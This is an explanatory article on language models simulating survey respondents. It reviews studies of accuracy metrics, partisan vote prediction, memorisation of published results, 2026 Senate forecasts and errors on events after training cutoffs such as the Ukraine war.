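# Language-model simulation of human respondents on settled and novel questions

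## What is a synthetic respondent, and how is its accuracy measured?

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a person with given traits would. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, coined the term "silicon sampling" for building a whole survey sample this way. Pollsters are interested mainly because real respondents have become scarce and expensive. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

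Simulated surveys also provide evidence about how well AI systems can predict what people want. A system that defers to a person can ask what they want, or it can predict the answer and act on the prediction. Predicting saves the person's time, but a wrong prediction may go unnoticed unless someone checks it. Researchers who simulate surveys have made many such checks, comparing predicted answers with real ones for thousands of people and hundreds of questions. This evidence applies only loosely to AI systems that defer to a person, since most of the studies predict strangers' answers from a handful of traits, while such a system might know a good deal about the person it works for. Some studies come closer by building a digital twin, a synthetic respondent based on one real person's earlier answers.

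A language model is a probability distribution over the next word of a text, given the words before it. Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024), in *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, write this as P(xₙ | xₙ₋₁, …, x₀), where each x is a word or part of a word. Developers fit the distribution to billions of documents from books and the internet. To predict such text well, a model has to learn a lot about people, such as which opinions are likelier to follow "a lifelong Republican from Texas". The documents stop at a date called the training cutoff, and the trained model contains nothing later. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is further training that makes the raw model follow requests and give approved kinds of answer. In one common version, human raters compare several candidate responses against a checklist of the developer's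 goals, and training shifts the model towards the ones they choose. A tuned model is much easier to survey than a raw one, which only continues the text it receives, but its answers no longer simply follow the statistics of what people wrote.

### One simulation, step by step

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a typical procedure in enough detail to follow. Verasight, which produced the paper, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it publishes its prompts along with its results.

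Morris started with a June 2025 poll of 1,500 American adults. For each person, Morris inserted their self-reported age, gender, race, education, income, state, region, ideology and party into a fixed paragraph of text to create a persona. One persona described a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $75,000, a moderate who votes as an independent. Morris instructed the model to act as a substitute for a human respondent, gave it the persona, a question and the permitted answers, and asked for the most likely answer word for word. One question was whether the respondent approved of Donald Trump's handling of the presidency, on a scale from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", with a "don't know" option. Morris randomized the direction of the scale, as pollsters do with people, because the order of options can affect the answer.

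The 1,500 prompts produced a simulated data set with the same structure as the human one. Morris weighted both in the same way. Weighting corrects a sample that does not match the population. For example, if a poll reaches too few young adults, each one is counted as slightly more than one person. Morris then compared the two sets of percentages.

Some simulations do not begin with a real respondent. Morris and his colleagues later drew 1,000 profiles from US census records, which contain no political information, and used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 survey interviews to fill in each profile's party, ideology, past vote, economic outlook and news source. This method does not need a new human sample, but it adds another source of error. The filled-in traits alone differed from the real distributions by about 3.6 percentage points, before the language model had answered any questions.

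The procedure leaves open many choices that affect the results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examines four of them: the model, its temperature (how much randomness enters its output) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the persona, and the way of drawing answers on a scale. In Morris's first study, switching between OpenAI models changed the average error from 4 points to 23. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US political survey and found severe sensitivity to prompt wording. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to one model and one prompt, and it is risky to generalize it to other language models.

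### Three ways of asking

Morris's procedure collects one answer from each persona and tallies the answers. This is the most literal way to imitate a survey, but it tends to erase minority views within a group when the model always returns the most likely answer.

Researchers can instead collect a probability for each option from each persona. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a persona's whole profile and 16 questions, and asked it to weight the options for each question so that the weights summed to one. The model might give a persona a 65 percent chance of approving of Trump, a 30 percent chance of disapproving and a 5 percent chance of saying "don't know". The population estimate is the weighted average of these probabilities over all personas. Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the first word of each possible answer, rather than asking it to state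 them.

Researchers can also skip personas and ask the model, in one call, what percentage of American adults would choose each option. Morris and colleagues used this kind of estimate to adjust their persona-based results, shifting all the personas' probabilities by the same amount in log-odds until the total lay halfway between the original persona-based figure and the direct estimate. Researchers can also ask directly about a group instead of the whole population, as several earlier studies did.

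Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting an answer from a model while holding everything else constant. They generated 32 million simulated responses using ten openly available models and four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Asking the model to state a probability for every option best matched the answers of whole groups. Forcing the model to choose one valid option best predicted individual people's answers on most of the surveys. Using the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer, a popular method in earlier research, often did worse on both measures.

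### What the accuracy measures capture

The topline is the share of the whole population giving each answer. Researchers usually score a simulated topline by its mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the simulated and real shares across the answer options, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. The following example uses an invented approval question, with all figures in percentage points.

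| Answer | Real share | Simulated share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 41 | 44 | 3 |
| Disapprove | 55 | 56 | 1 |
| Don't know | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gaps sum to 8, and a third of that is 2.7 points. A guess that assigned a third of the population to each answer would score 19.6. Some studies instead report total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps, or 4 points here. This is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

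An average like this can hide large differences between questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, compared 305 answer options from 52 questions and found a mean absolute error of 14.5 points, but the error on single questions ranged from 2.5 to 33 points. A small error can also matter more than a large one. A simulation that turns a real 48–52 split into 52–48 is off by only 4 points but gets the winner wrong, whereas one that turns 70–30 into 80–20 is off by 10 points and still gets the winner right.

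A subgroup estimate is the share giving each answer within one group, such as Republicans or young adults. It can be badly wrong even when the topline is perfect, because errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other favor a policy. If the simulation returns 75 and 25 percent, the real and simulated toplines are both 50 percent, but each party's figure is off by 15 points. In Morris and colleagues' simulation, the topline error averaged 6.6 points across 16 questions, but the error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the simulation pulled both parties towards an even split. Smith (2026) reports the opposite error in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study in which synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between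 demographic groups.

Individual-level accuracy, a stricter measure again, is how often the simulated answer matches the one that the same person gave. In Morris's first study, the model misclassified roughly 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approvers, and mistakes in the other direction offset many of these in the topline. A perfect score is out of reach, partly because people do not always repeat their own answers. Some researchers therefore use that consistency as the ceiling. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which digital twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers (an invented figure), that score would mean a match on 68 percent. Some people also answer in ways that their description would not predict.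 Among the hardest cases that Ahnert and colleagues found in American election data was a Californian who identified as a strong Democrat and reported voting for Trump in 2016. A predictor given only those traits should not be expected to get that vote right.

Correlation measures whether simulated figures rise and fall together with real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, but not whether their levels match. If real support for four policies is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent and the simulation returns 30, 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1 while every estimate is 10 points too high. The simulation ranks the policies correctly, but an error of that size could make it wrong about whether a policy has majority support. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a large European survey, adding the name of a country to the prompt raised the median correlation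 between simulated and observed country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The country name therefore helped predict which countries score higher, but the correlation does not measure how far off any one country's average was.

Spread is how much answers differ from person to person within a population or group. On a scale from 1 to 5, a public split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one in which everybody answers 3. If a study compared only averages, the second would count as a perfect simulation of the first. Comparing the share of people who chose each option would show the difference, which is one reason to prefer shares. The Pew study found a problem with spread too, because its synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal.

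### The sampling floor

A real poll of the same size would also have some error by chance alone. This error is called the sampling floor, and all of these errors should be compared with it rather than with zero.

For a simple random sample of n people and a true share p, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a share of 50 percent, this is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, is smaller because the standard error gives extra weight to large misses. For the bell-shaped distribution that sampling produces, the mean absolute error is the standard error times √(2/π), about 0.8, or 1.3 points in this example.

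Shares far from 50 percent have lower floors. In the invented approval question, the floors for 41, 55 and 4 percent are about 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5 points, which average 1.0. The simulation's error of 2.7 points is therefore nearly three times what chance would give a real poll of 1,000. Most of the excess comes from the missing "don't know" answers, because a real poll would hardly ever get that share wrong by 4 points.

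Morris and colleagues estimate their floor from their own survey data instead of using a formula. They draw 100 random samples of 1,000 respondents and average how far the results of each sample differ from the full results.

The human benchmark is usually a sample itself, and two independent polls of 1,000 people will differ by about 1.8 points on average when opinion is evenly split. Weighting adds further uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 points for a survey of 5,119 people, where the simple formula would give about 1.4. (A published margin is conventionally about twice the standard error, so this 1.6 is a different quantity from the one above.) Real polls also have errors unrelated to chance, for example when the people who refuse to take part differ from those who agree. The floor is therefore a demanding standard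 that actual polls often fail to reach.

Adding more synthetic respondents does little to improve a simulation's accuracy. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the topline error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample reduces random noise, but most of the error came from the model and the personas' filled-in traits. A margin of error calculated from the number of synthetic respondents is therefore a very poor measure of their accuracy.

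### Settled questions and three kinds of novel question

All of these scores depend on what the survey asks. A settled question is one that many published polls have asked and most people already have a view on, such as whether the president is doing a good job. The training data probably contain the answer many times, broken down by party and age. A question can be novel in at least three ways, and something different is missing in each case.

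A recent-event question is about something that happened after the model's training cutoff, such as whether the mayor handled last week's flood well. People in the town have opinions, but the model's training data contains no record of the flood or the reaction to it. Morris and colleagues included a national case, the US airstrikes in Venezuela in January 2026, and asked how much respondents had heard about them.

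An unasked question is one that no survey available to the model has included, though its subject may be very old. For example, many people have firm views on whether a neighbor may park in front of their house. If no pollster has ever asked about this, the model has to work from related material, which might include arguments on local forums or polls about other disputes between neighbors.

An unconsidered question is one on which people have not yet formed a view, such as whether a delivery robot or a pushchair should give way on a narrow pavement. Most people could answer on the spot, but their answer might well depend on the phrasing. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and argues that a measurement requires something that already exists. For an unconsidered question, there is probably no existing opinion to measure. Morris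 and colleagues tried to account for this by telling the model how common "don't know" should be: 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval, and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policy questions. This correction is sensible, but it means the simulated "don't know" shares partly reflect the researchers' own judgment about who has an opinion.

Studies often treat these kinds as one. Morris and colleagues contrast familiar questions with "newer or lower-profile" ones, a group that includes both the Venezuela strikes and statehood for Washington, DC, which pollsters had been asking about for years. Morris's first study asked about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, as part of a political program known as the Abundance Agenda. He chose this topic because the debate was newer than the model's training data. Few if any pollsters had put the question in that form, and 29 percent of the real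 respondents said they did not know or were not sure, which suggests that many had never thought about it. A large error on such a question could come from the lack of news in the training data, the lack of earlier polls or the respondents' lack of opinions, and researchers cannot separate these causes using one score.

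## How accurate are language models on familiar partisan questions?

The strongest evidence for synthetic respondents comes from American elections. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, released in 2020, against the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. They turned each respondent into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The 2020 backstories omitted feelings about the flag and state of residence. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers measured the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name as the next word, and counted a probability above 50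 percent for the Republican as a Republican vote.

They compared these simulated votes with the reported ones using the tetrachoric correlation. This measure treats each yes-or-no variable as a continuous, bell-shaped scale cut in two, and estimates how closely the two scales are related. Here, each scale would be a person's leaning towards the Republican candidate. The correlation was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020.

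GPT-3's estimates of overall vote share were less impressive. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1 percent in 2012, compared with the 40.4 percent of real respondents who reported voting Republican. The figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent in 2020. The error grew from 1.3 points to 6.0 over the three elections, while the correlation rose. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so 2020 is the only one of the three results that the text could not have included. In that year, GPT-3 separated Trump voters from Biden voters very well but overstated Trump's support.

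Accuracy also depended heavily on how partisan the respondent was. The table gives the percentage of people whose simulated vote matched the vote they reported.

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Strong partisans | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Weak partisans | 74 | 74 | 82 |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Independents who do not | 59 | 62 | 53 |

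A coin toss would match the votes of about half of the independents in the bottom row, so GPT-3 did little better than chance for them in 2012 and 2016 and barely better in 2020, when the correlation fell to 0.02. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists expect these voters to be hard to predict because they know and care less about politics and feel more torn between the parties. That may be right, but such voters can decide close elections.

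### Algorithmic fidelity and its re-examination

Argyle and colleagues drew a broader claim from these results. The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a language model's unprompted answers will not match the public's. The remedy they proposed is to take the mix of people from a real survey and use the model only for the link between a person and an answer:

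P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with each backstory. The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of the vote given the backstory. The method works only if the model gets P(V | B) right. The researchers call this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people.

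"Out of One, Many" sets four minimum criteria for algorithmic fidelity, or how accurately a model reproduces the response patterns of human groups. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, and should be able to infer the main traits of the persona it was given from a response. Responses should follow naturally from that persona in form, tone and content. The relationships among traits, ideas and behavior should also match those in human data, a criterion called pattern correspondence. The researchers gave no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated evidence on each topic.

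GPT-3 did well on the researchers' own tests of these criteria. In one, 2,873 people read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists to be human. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of the GPT-3 lists, where chance would give 33 percent. To test pattern correspondence, the researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to all but one of a set of questions from the 2016 survey and had it supply the missing answer. They then measured the association between each pair of answers in the human and simulated data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between the two datasets was only 0.026, although positive and negative differences can cancel in that average.

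Cummins reran this last test in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, using 500 of the respondents and 66 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, prompt format and persona detail. Thirteen combinations did not produce enough usable answers, because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. For the other 53, Cummins correlated the strengths of association in the simulated data with those in the human data. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 data scored 0.72, so Argyle and colleagues' result was better than a typical reasonable set-up would have given, but within the range of the other results. Newer models did not do consistently better than older ones.

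Cummins did not rerun the vote-choice test and so does not directly dispute the correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, though they too come from one model and one prompt. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) reviews a study by Bisbee and colleagues that found similar problems. Using GPT-3.5 and the same American survey, Bisbee and colleagues obtained average scores close to the real ones, but the relationships between people's traits and their answers differed, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the date it was run.

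Researchers who have some real answers can partly protect themselves against choosing a poor set-up. Cummins picked the best set-up using half of the 500 respondents, and its correlation fell only from 0.88 in that half to 0.80 in the other. The same approach failed in a smaller study of 85 people and two psychological scales. The set-up that reproduced the relationship between the scales almost perfectly in one half of the sample missed it by 0.38 in the other. Researchers with no real answers cannot tell whether their set-up is a good one.

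### Party does most of the work

Argyle and colleagues also removed parts of the 2016 backstories to see which ones mattered. Party and ideology could each predict the vote on its own, though party was the better predictor. No single element gave the full accuracy, so GPT-3 was combining several of them. But adding the person's state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse.

This suggests that the models score highly because they have learned the link between party and vote. Americans who call themselves strong Republicans nearly always vote for Republicans, and a lot of text about American politics reflects this. With that link, a model needs little else to predict most people's votes, and a persona that includes the person's past vote makes the task even easier. The explanation also fits the table above, where accuracy falls as party attachment weakens.

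A simple rule could match some of the highest scores. Among liberals in 2016, 95 percent of GPT-3's simulated votes matched the real ones, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was only 0.25. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so a kappa of 0.25 implies that about 93 percent of the votes would have matched by chance. Chance agreement was this high because nearly all liberals voted for Clinton and GPT-3 predicted that nearly all of them would. The rule "liberals vote for Clinton" would have matched about as many votes. For the whole 2016 sample, kappa was 0.73, far above chance, but a rule that assigned every partisan to their own party's candidate would also be far above chance.

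A fairer comparison is with a regression, a standard statistical model that uses real answers to estimate how much weight each trait should have. If a regression on the same traits predicts equally well, the language model has extracted no information from the backstory that ordinary survey analysis would miss. A language model can make predictions without real answers to the question or a very similar one, which a regression needs. This advantage matters little on a settled question, because the answers already exist.

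### Germany and Chile

Von der Heyde and colleagues made this comparison in Germany, where voters choose among six main parties. They built personas for 1,905 people who had told the German Longitudinal Election Study how they voted in the 2017 federal election. The personas included the usual demographics, party identification and its strength, left-right ideology, religiosity, and views on immigration and income inequality. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 in German five times per persona. The election was well before the model's training cutoff in June 2021, so the training data probably covered the campaign and the result.

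On average, only 46 percent of the predictions matched the person's reported vote. This figure is not directly comparable with the American ones, since guessing among six parties is harder than guessing between two candidates. Comparing GPT-3.5 with the regression avoids this problem because both predicted the same choice from the same information. The researchers scored both methods with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people assigned to a party who really voted for it with the share of its real voters that the method found. The regression scored 0.62 overall. For the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), it scored above 0.5, while GPT-3.5 scored around 0.3. The regression learned from these respondents' own votes, which inflates its scores somewhat, but the traits clearly contained information that GPT-3.5 did not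 use.

The pattern of mistakes supports the party explanation. GPT-3.5 usually predicted that people would vote for the party they identified with, and this was usually correct. But only about half of the people who voted for the FDP, the AfD or one of the small parties identified with the party they chose, and the predictions were less accurate for the rest. The simulation underestimated the vote for all of these parties and overestimated the Greens, the Left and the number of non-voters. Its estimates for the two largest parties did not differ significantly from the survey.

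GPT-3.5 also missed what people were against. In the survey, identifying with the Greens made an AfD vote less likely, and identifying with the AfD made a Green vote less likely, but the simulated votes showed neither effect. Wanting to limit immigration made a Green vote less likely in both data sets, but it made an AfD vote more likely only in the survey. Living in eastern Germany and being a woman also affected some of the simulated votes in ways that the survey did not show once other traits were taken into account. These results come from one model, now several generations old, and a current model might well do better. They show that success with American voters did not carry over to a country where party identity predicts the vote less well.

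Even within one country, GPT simulates vote choice significantly more accurately than public opinions. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports this gap across languages and political systems, and suggests that it arises because ideology and partisanship alone predict opinions less well than votes.

A Chilean study seems at first to be an exception. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) simulated 1,482 participants in a face-to-face national survey from August and September 2024. On the question about confidence in political parties, accuracy was 94 percent and F1 was 0.911. The researchers describe the performance on trust questions as excellent.

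However, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had identical scores on this question, to three decimal places. A model that gave every persona the same answer would produce these scores if 94 percent of real people gave that answer. Its accuracy would be 0.94. Its precision, weighted by how common each answer is, would be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, and the published figure is 0.883. Its F1 would be 0.94 × (2 × 0.94 / 1.94), or 0.911. The two GPT models' identical scores on trust in Congress fit the same calculation, with 89 percent in place of 94. The models had almost certainly learned that Chileans distrust parties and Congress, and applied this to everyone. That matches the overall survey result, but it doesn't require simulating individual people.

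The models did much worse on questions where Chileans disagreed more. The 13 models tested matched between 44 and 55 percent of answers about the state of the national economy, and adding people's ideology and interest in politics to the persona did not reliably help. In an analysis of GPT-4o-mini, the choice of question explained far more of the variation in accuracy than the respondent's age, gender or place of residence. Compared with the question about the current economy, F1 was 40 percentage points higher for trust in parties and 18 points lower for whether democracy is always preferable. A model can therefore score high on a familiar question either because nearly everyone gives the same answer or because answers are strongly linked to party.

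### Do the models simulate or recall?

A language model could also score well because the survey's published results were in its training data. Doudkin (2026) tested this in September 2026 in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, using six sets of questions from surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though the paper's main results count against how companies usually validate them.

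Doudkin first gave three models the name and date of each survey and the question, asked for the published percentages, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. All 180 requests ended in a refusal. When Doudkin removed that option and required a best recollection, two of the models complied. Their errors averaged 7.1 and 7.3 points over the six sets, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 points when the prompt asked for an estimate without naming the survey. This small improvement suggests some recall of the published results.

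The models' most accurate estimates were for an American set of 13 life events, such as marrying, visiting an emergency room or being a victim of crime. When Doudkin asked what percentage of Americans would report each event, without any personas, the three models erred by 2.1 to 2.9 points on average. The best guess available to somebody with no knowledge of the subject, which is to give all 13 events the same well-chosen percentage, would err by 9.4 points. The models clearly had information about how common these events are. (None of the questions is partisan, so the result says nothing about the link between party and vote.)

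These probes make it unlikely that the models were copying a stored table. In the survey, 3.9 percent of people had been victims of a crime, but the models estimated 8.4 percent without the survey's name and 10.1 percent with it. Access to the table should have corrected that error. The probes do not rule out that a model started from an earlier wave of the same survey, or from official figures on marriages and hospital visits, and adjusted them. Refusals are also weak evidence, since a model may decline to quote a figure that still influences its estimates. The constant guess is easy to beat, because anyone who realizes that more people visit an emergency room than get married in a given period could do better.

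For a more demanding test, Doudkin used the survey's raw data to calculate unpublished figures for how common the 13 events were in three narrow groups, such as men aged 18 to 29 in the South with no more than a high school education. Doudkin chose groups that differed strongly from the national average. Using the national figures for every group gave an average error of 7.0 points. Simulated panels of group members had an average error of 7.7 points, even with the better of two ways of collecting answers, and asking the models directly about the group gave 7.5. In a follow-up with 30 more groups and two models, the best panel errors were 6.1 and 5.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the national figures. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, but the simulated levels were wrong.

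The personas in this test had only four demographic traits and no party, so simulations of vote choice might have done better. The result still weakens the common argument that synthetic respondents are credible because they match published national figures. A simulation can match a national figure because the model already contains some information about that figure, so the match is little evidence that it can represent the people behind it.

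Simulation and recall overlap on partisan questions. When GPT-3 predicted votes in the 2020 election, it could not have recalled the result, but it could use the relationship between party and vote in earlier elections. Recalling that relationship helps prediction as long as the relationship holds.

### The 2026 Senate races

The US midterm elections of November 2026 allowed researchers to test a language model on a familiar question before the answer existed. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races, which they made final five weeks before election day. For each state, they drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population table, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated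 each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers compared the forecasts with preliminary results and with polling averages from the day they made the forecasts final.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

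The margin is the gap between the two main candidates' shares. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and real margins across the 14 races. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so two races with misses of 2 and 10 points have a mean absolute error of 6 but a root-mean-square error of √((4 + 100)/2), or 7.2. Errors in a margin are twice as large as errors in a share, because each point that one candidate gains is a point that the other loses. An error of 8.3 points in the margin therefore corresponds to about 4 points in each candidate's share, and the 4-point figure is the one to compare with the errors in shares given earlier.

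The synthetic forecasts did worse partly because they had a stronger overall lean. Mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so the lean can be subtracted. This leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls, which halves the gap. With 14 races, all subject to the same national mood, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The test provides no evidence that synthetic respondents are better than polls, but it is too small to show how much worse they are.

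The result suits Verasight's business, and the company built the losing method itself. A company that specializes in synthetic polling might have built a better one. But the method benefited considerably from human data. The 2024 result and Pew's surveys determined what kinds of people the personas represented, so some of its accuracy would have come from those sources rather than from GPT-6-sol's answers.

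The researchers also compared the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, group by group. The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. Its largest errors were among young voters, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents who lean to neither party, the group on which GPT-3 had done little better than chance.

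## What happens when a question concerns events after the model was trained?

Forecasts of the 2026 Senate races could rely on the long-standing pattern that most Americans vote for the party they identify with. Events sometimes break such patterns, and a model trained earlier has no record of the change. An early example is *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023), in which Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to simulate answers to seven questions from the Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of about 60,000 Americans. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, but the survey took place in the fall of 2022, more than six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

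### ChatGPT personas and the war in Ukraine

The researchers created 80 personas by combining five ideologies, four age ranges, two genders and two racial categories. They prompted the model 100 times per persona for each question, collecting 56,000 responses for about $18. Each prompt asked for a number giving the persona's position, followed by a short letter to the editor from that persona. The researchers chose questions on which age or gender mattered a good deal and ideology mattered less than usual, so the test was harder than one using typical partisan questions.

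The table gives results by ideological group for the six questions not about Ukraine. The percentage error is the average gap between the simulated and real scores, as a percentage of the real score.

| Question | Correlation across ideological groups | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban abortion in all circumstances | 0.98 | 6 |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | about 10 or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 0.93 | 38 |
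| More background checks for young gun buyers | 0.91 | 29 |
| Increase fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23 |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares only five points, one per ideological group, and a simulation that puts the groups in the right order will usually score well. The percentage errors are also larger than they look. On the gun question, support counted as 1 and opposition as 2. If the real average were 1.1, meaning 90 percent support (an invented figure), an error of 29 percent would be about 32 percentage points of support. GPT-3.5 did worse on traits other than ideology. It missed that older people tend to feel safer around the police, and it exaggerated the difference between men and women on abortion.

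The simulation got even the pattern across ideological groups wrong on the seventh question, which was whether people agreed that the United States should stay out of the war that Russia had started by invading Ukraine in 2022. Real respondents overwhelmingly favored involvement, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. The simulated respondents favored it much less and differed more by ideology, and the "very liberal" personas opposed it. In *Using AI for Political Polling*, a later commentary on the same experiment, Berger, Schneier and colleagues add that the liberal personas likened the war to the Iraq War, while the conservative ones were hawkish. They note that most experts would have expected this split at the start of the decade.

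The error probably arose because GPT-3.5's training data contained many arguments about earlier American interventions, which people on the left had often opposed. A question about American involvement in a foreign war resembles those arguments, so the model gave the answer that a person with the persona's ideology would probably have given about the earlier wars. In one letter, a young liberal man objected to the loss of life and to the United States acting as the world's police force. But in 2022, a liberal who had opposed the Iraq war could easily support American involvement in Ukraine, because a Democratic president was leading the support for Ukraine, there were reports of Russian war crimes, and involvement mostly meant weapons, money and sanctions.

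The letters are only suggestive evidence for this explanation. GPT-3.5 gave each score before writing the letter, so the letter may justify the score without revealing what produced it. The human figures are also imperfect, because people could either select the statement or leave it blank, and the researchers recoded a blank as "strongly disagree". Some people who left it blank may have had no firm view, so the real support for involvement was probably less uniform than it appears. This would not explain why the simulation had the most liberal group oppose involvement.

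The same survey shows that a major event after the training cutoff does not always cause a large error. In June 2022, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights nationally. GPT-3.5's training data contained nothing about the ruling, yet its answers about the Court and abortion were the most accurate of the seven. The ruling gave liberals another reason to disapprove of the Court and conservatives another reason to approve of it, so the older pattern still held, whereas on Ukraine it did not.

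### Missing the event and missing the reaction

When a question concerns recent news, a model may have no record of the event or of how people reacted to it. If a model's training data end before an election, for example, a question about "the president" may produce answers about the wrong person. Naming the new president in the prompt corrects that mistake, but it does not provide information about how popular the new president has become.

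The formula that Argyle and colleagues used to justify silicon sampling makes the difference clearer. It depends on P(V | B), the probability of an answer V given a person's backstory B. After an event E, the simulation needs P(V | B, E), the probability of the answer for a person with that backstory who has lived through the event. Stating the event in the prompt supplies E. But the training data contain no examples of people with backstory B responding to E, so the model has to borrow from an earlier event, E′, that looks similar:

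P(V | B, E) ≈ P(V | B, E′)

The approximation is good when each group reacts to the new event as it did to the old one, E′. For Ukraine, E′ was apparently something like the Iraq war, and the approximation failed.

Sanders and colleagues had told the model about the event by adding the year to the survey's wording, so that the question referred explicitly to the 2022 invasion. The model had the most important fact and still got the reaction wrong. A survey answer also reflects more than the event itself. By the fall of 2022, Americans had had months to hear what their party's leaders said, watch the news and talk to other people, and one sentence about the invasion contains none of this. Similarly, a prompt can mention the 2026 airstrikes in Venezuela, as one of Morris and colleagues' questions did, without indicating how many Americans had heard of them.

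Researchers could add some of the missing context, for example by telling the model that President Biden strongly supported Ukraine. But they would have to know which facts had shaped opinion, and the more they said about how each group had reacted, the closer they would come to giving the model the answer. Berger and colleagues propose a more automatic solution, in which each persona reads the news and social media that similar people read. This could work once people's reactions are online, but there are few to find in the first hours after an event.

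### Later tests of changing opinion

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and current models have much more recent training data. *BioStudyBench* (October 2026), an evaluation of AI agents on new biomedical studies, lists developers' published cutoffs for eight models. The cutoffs range from September 2025 to June 2026. A current model may therefore be only months behind the news, though pollsters often most want to ask about the latest events.

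A follow-up to the Ukraine study could not test the same problem because its newer model was trained on later data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers with real ones on 84 questions from the same 2022 survey. The model's training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the survey data became public, so its training period included both the war and the public's reaction. When asked directly for the distribution of answers within a group, the model still produced averages that differed from the real ones by about 15 percent of the scale, with larger errors for strongly conservative groups than for moderates. Some of the error on a question about a recent event would therefore occur even if the model's training data covered that event.

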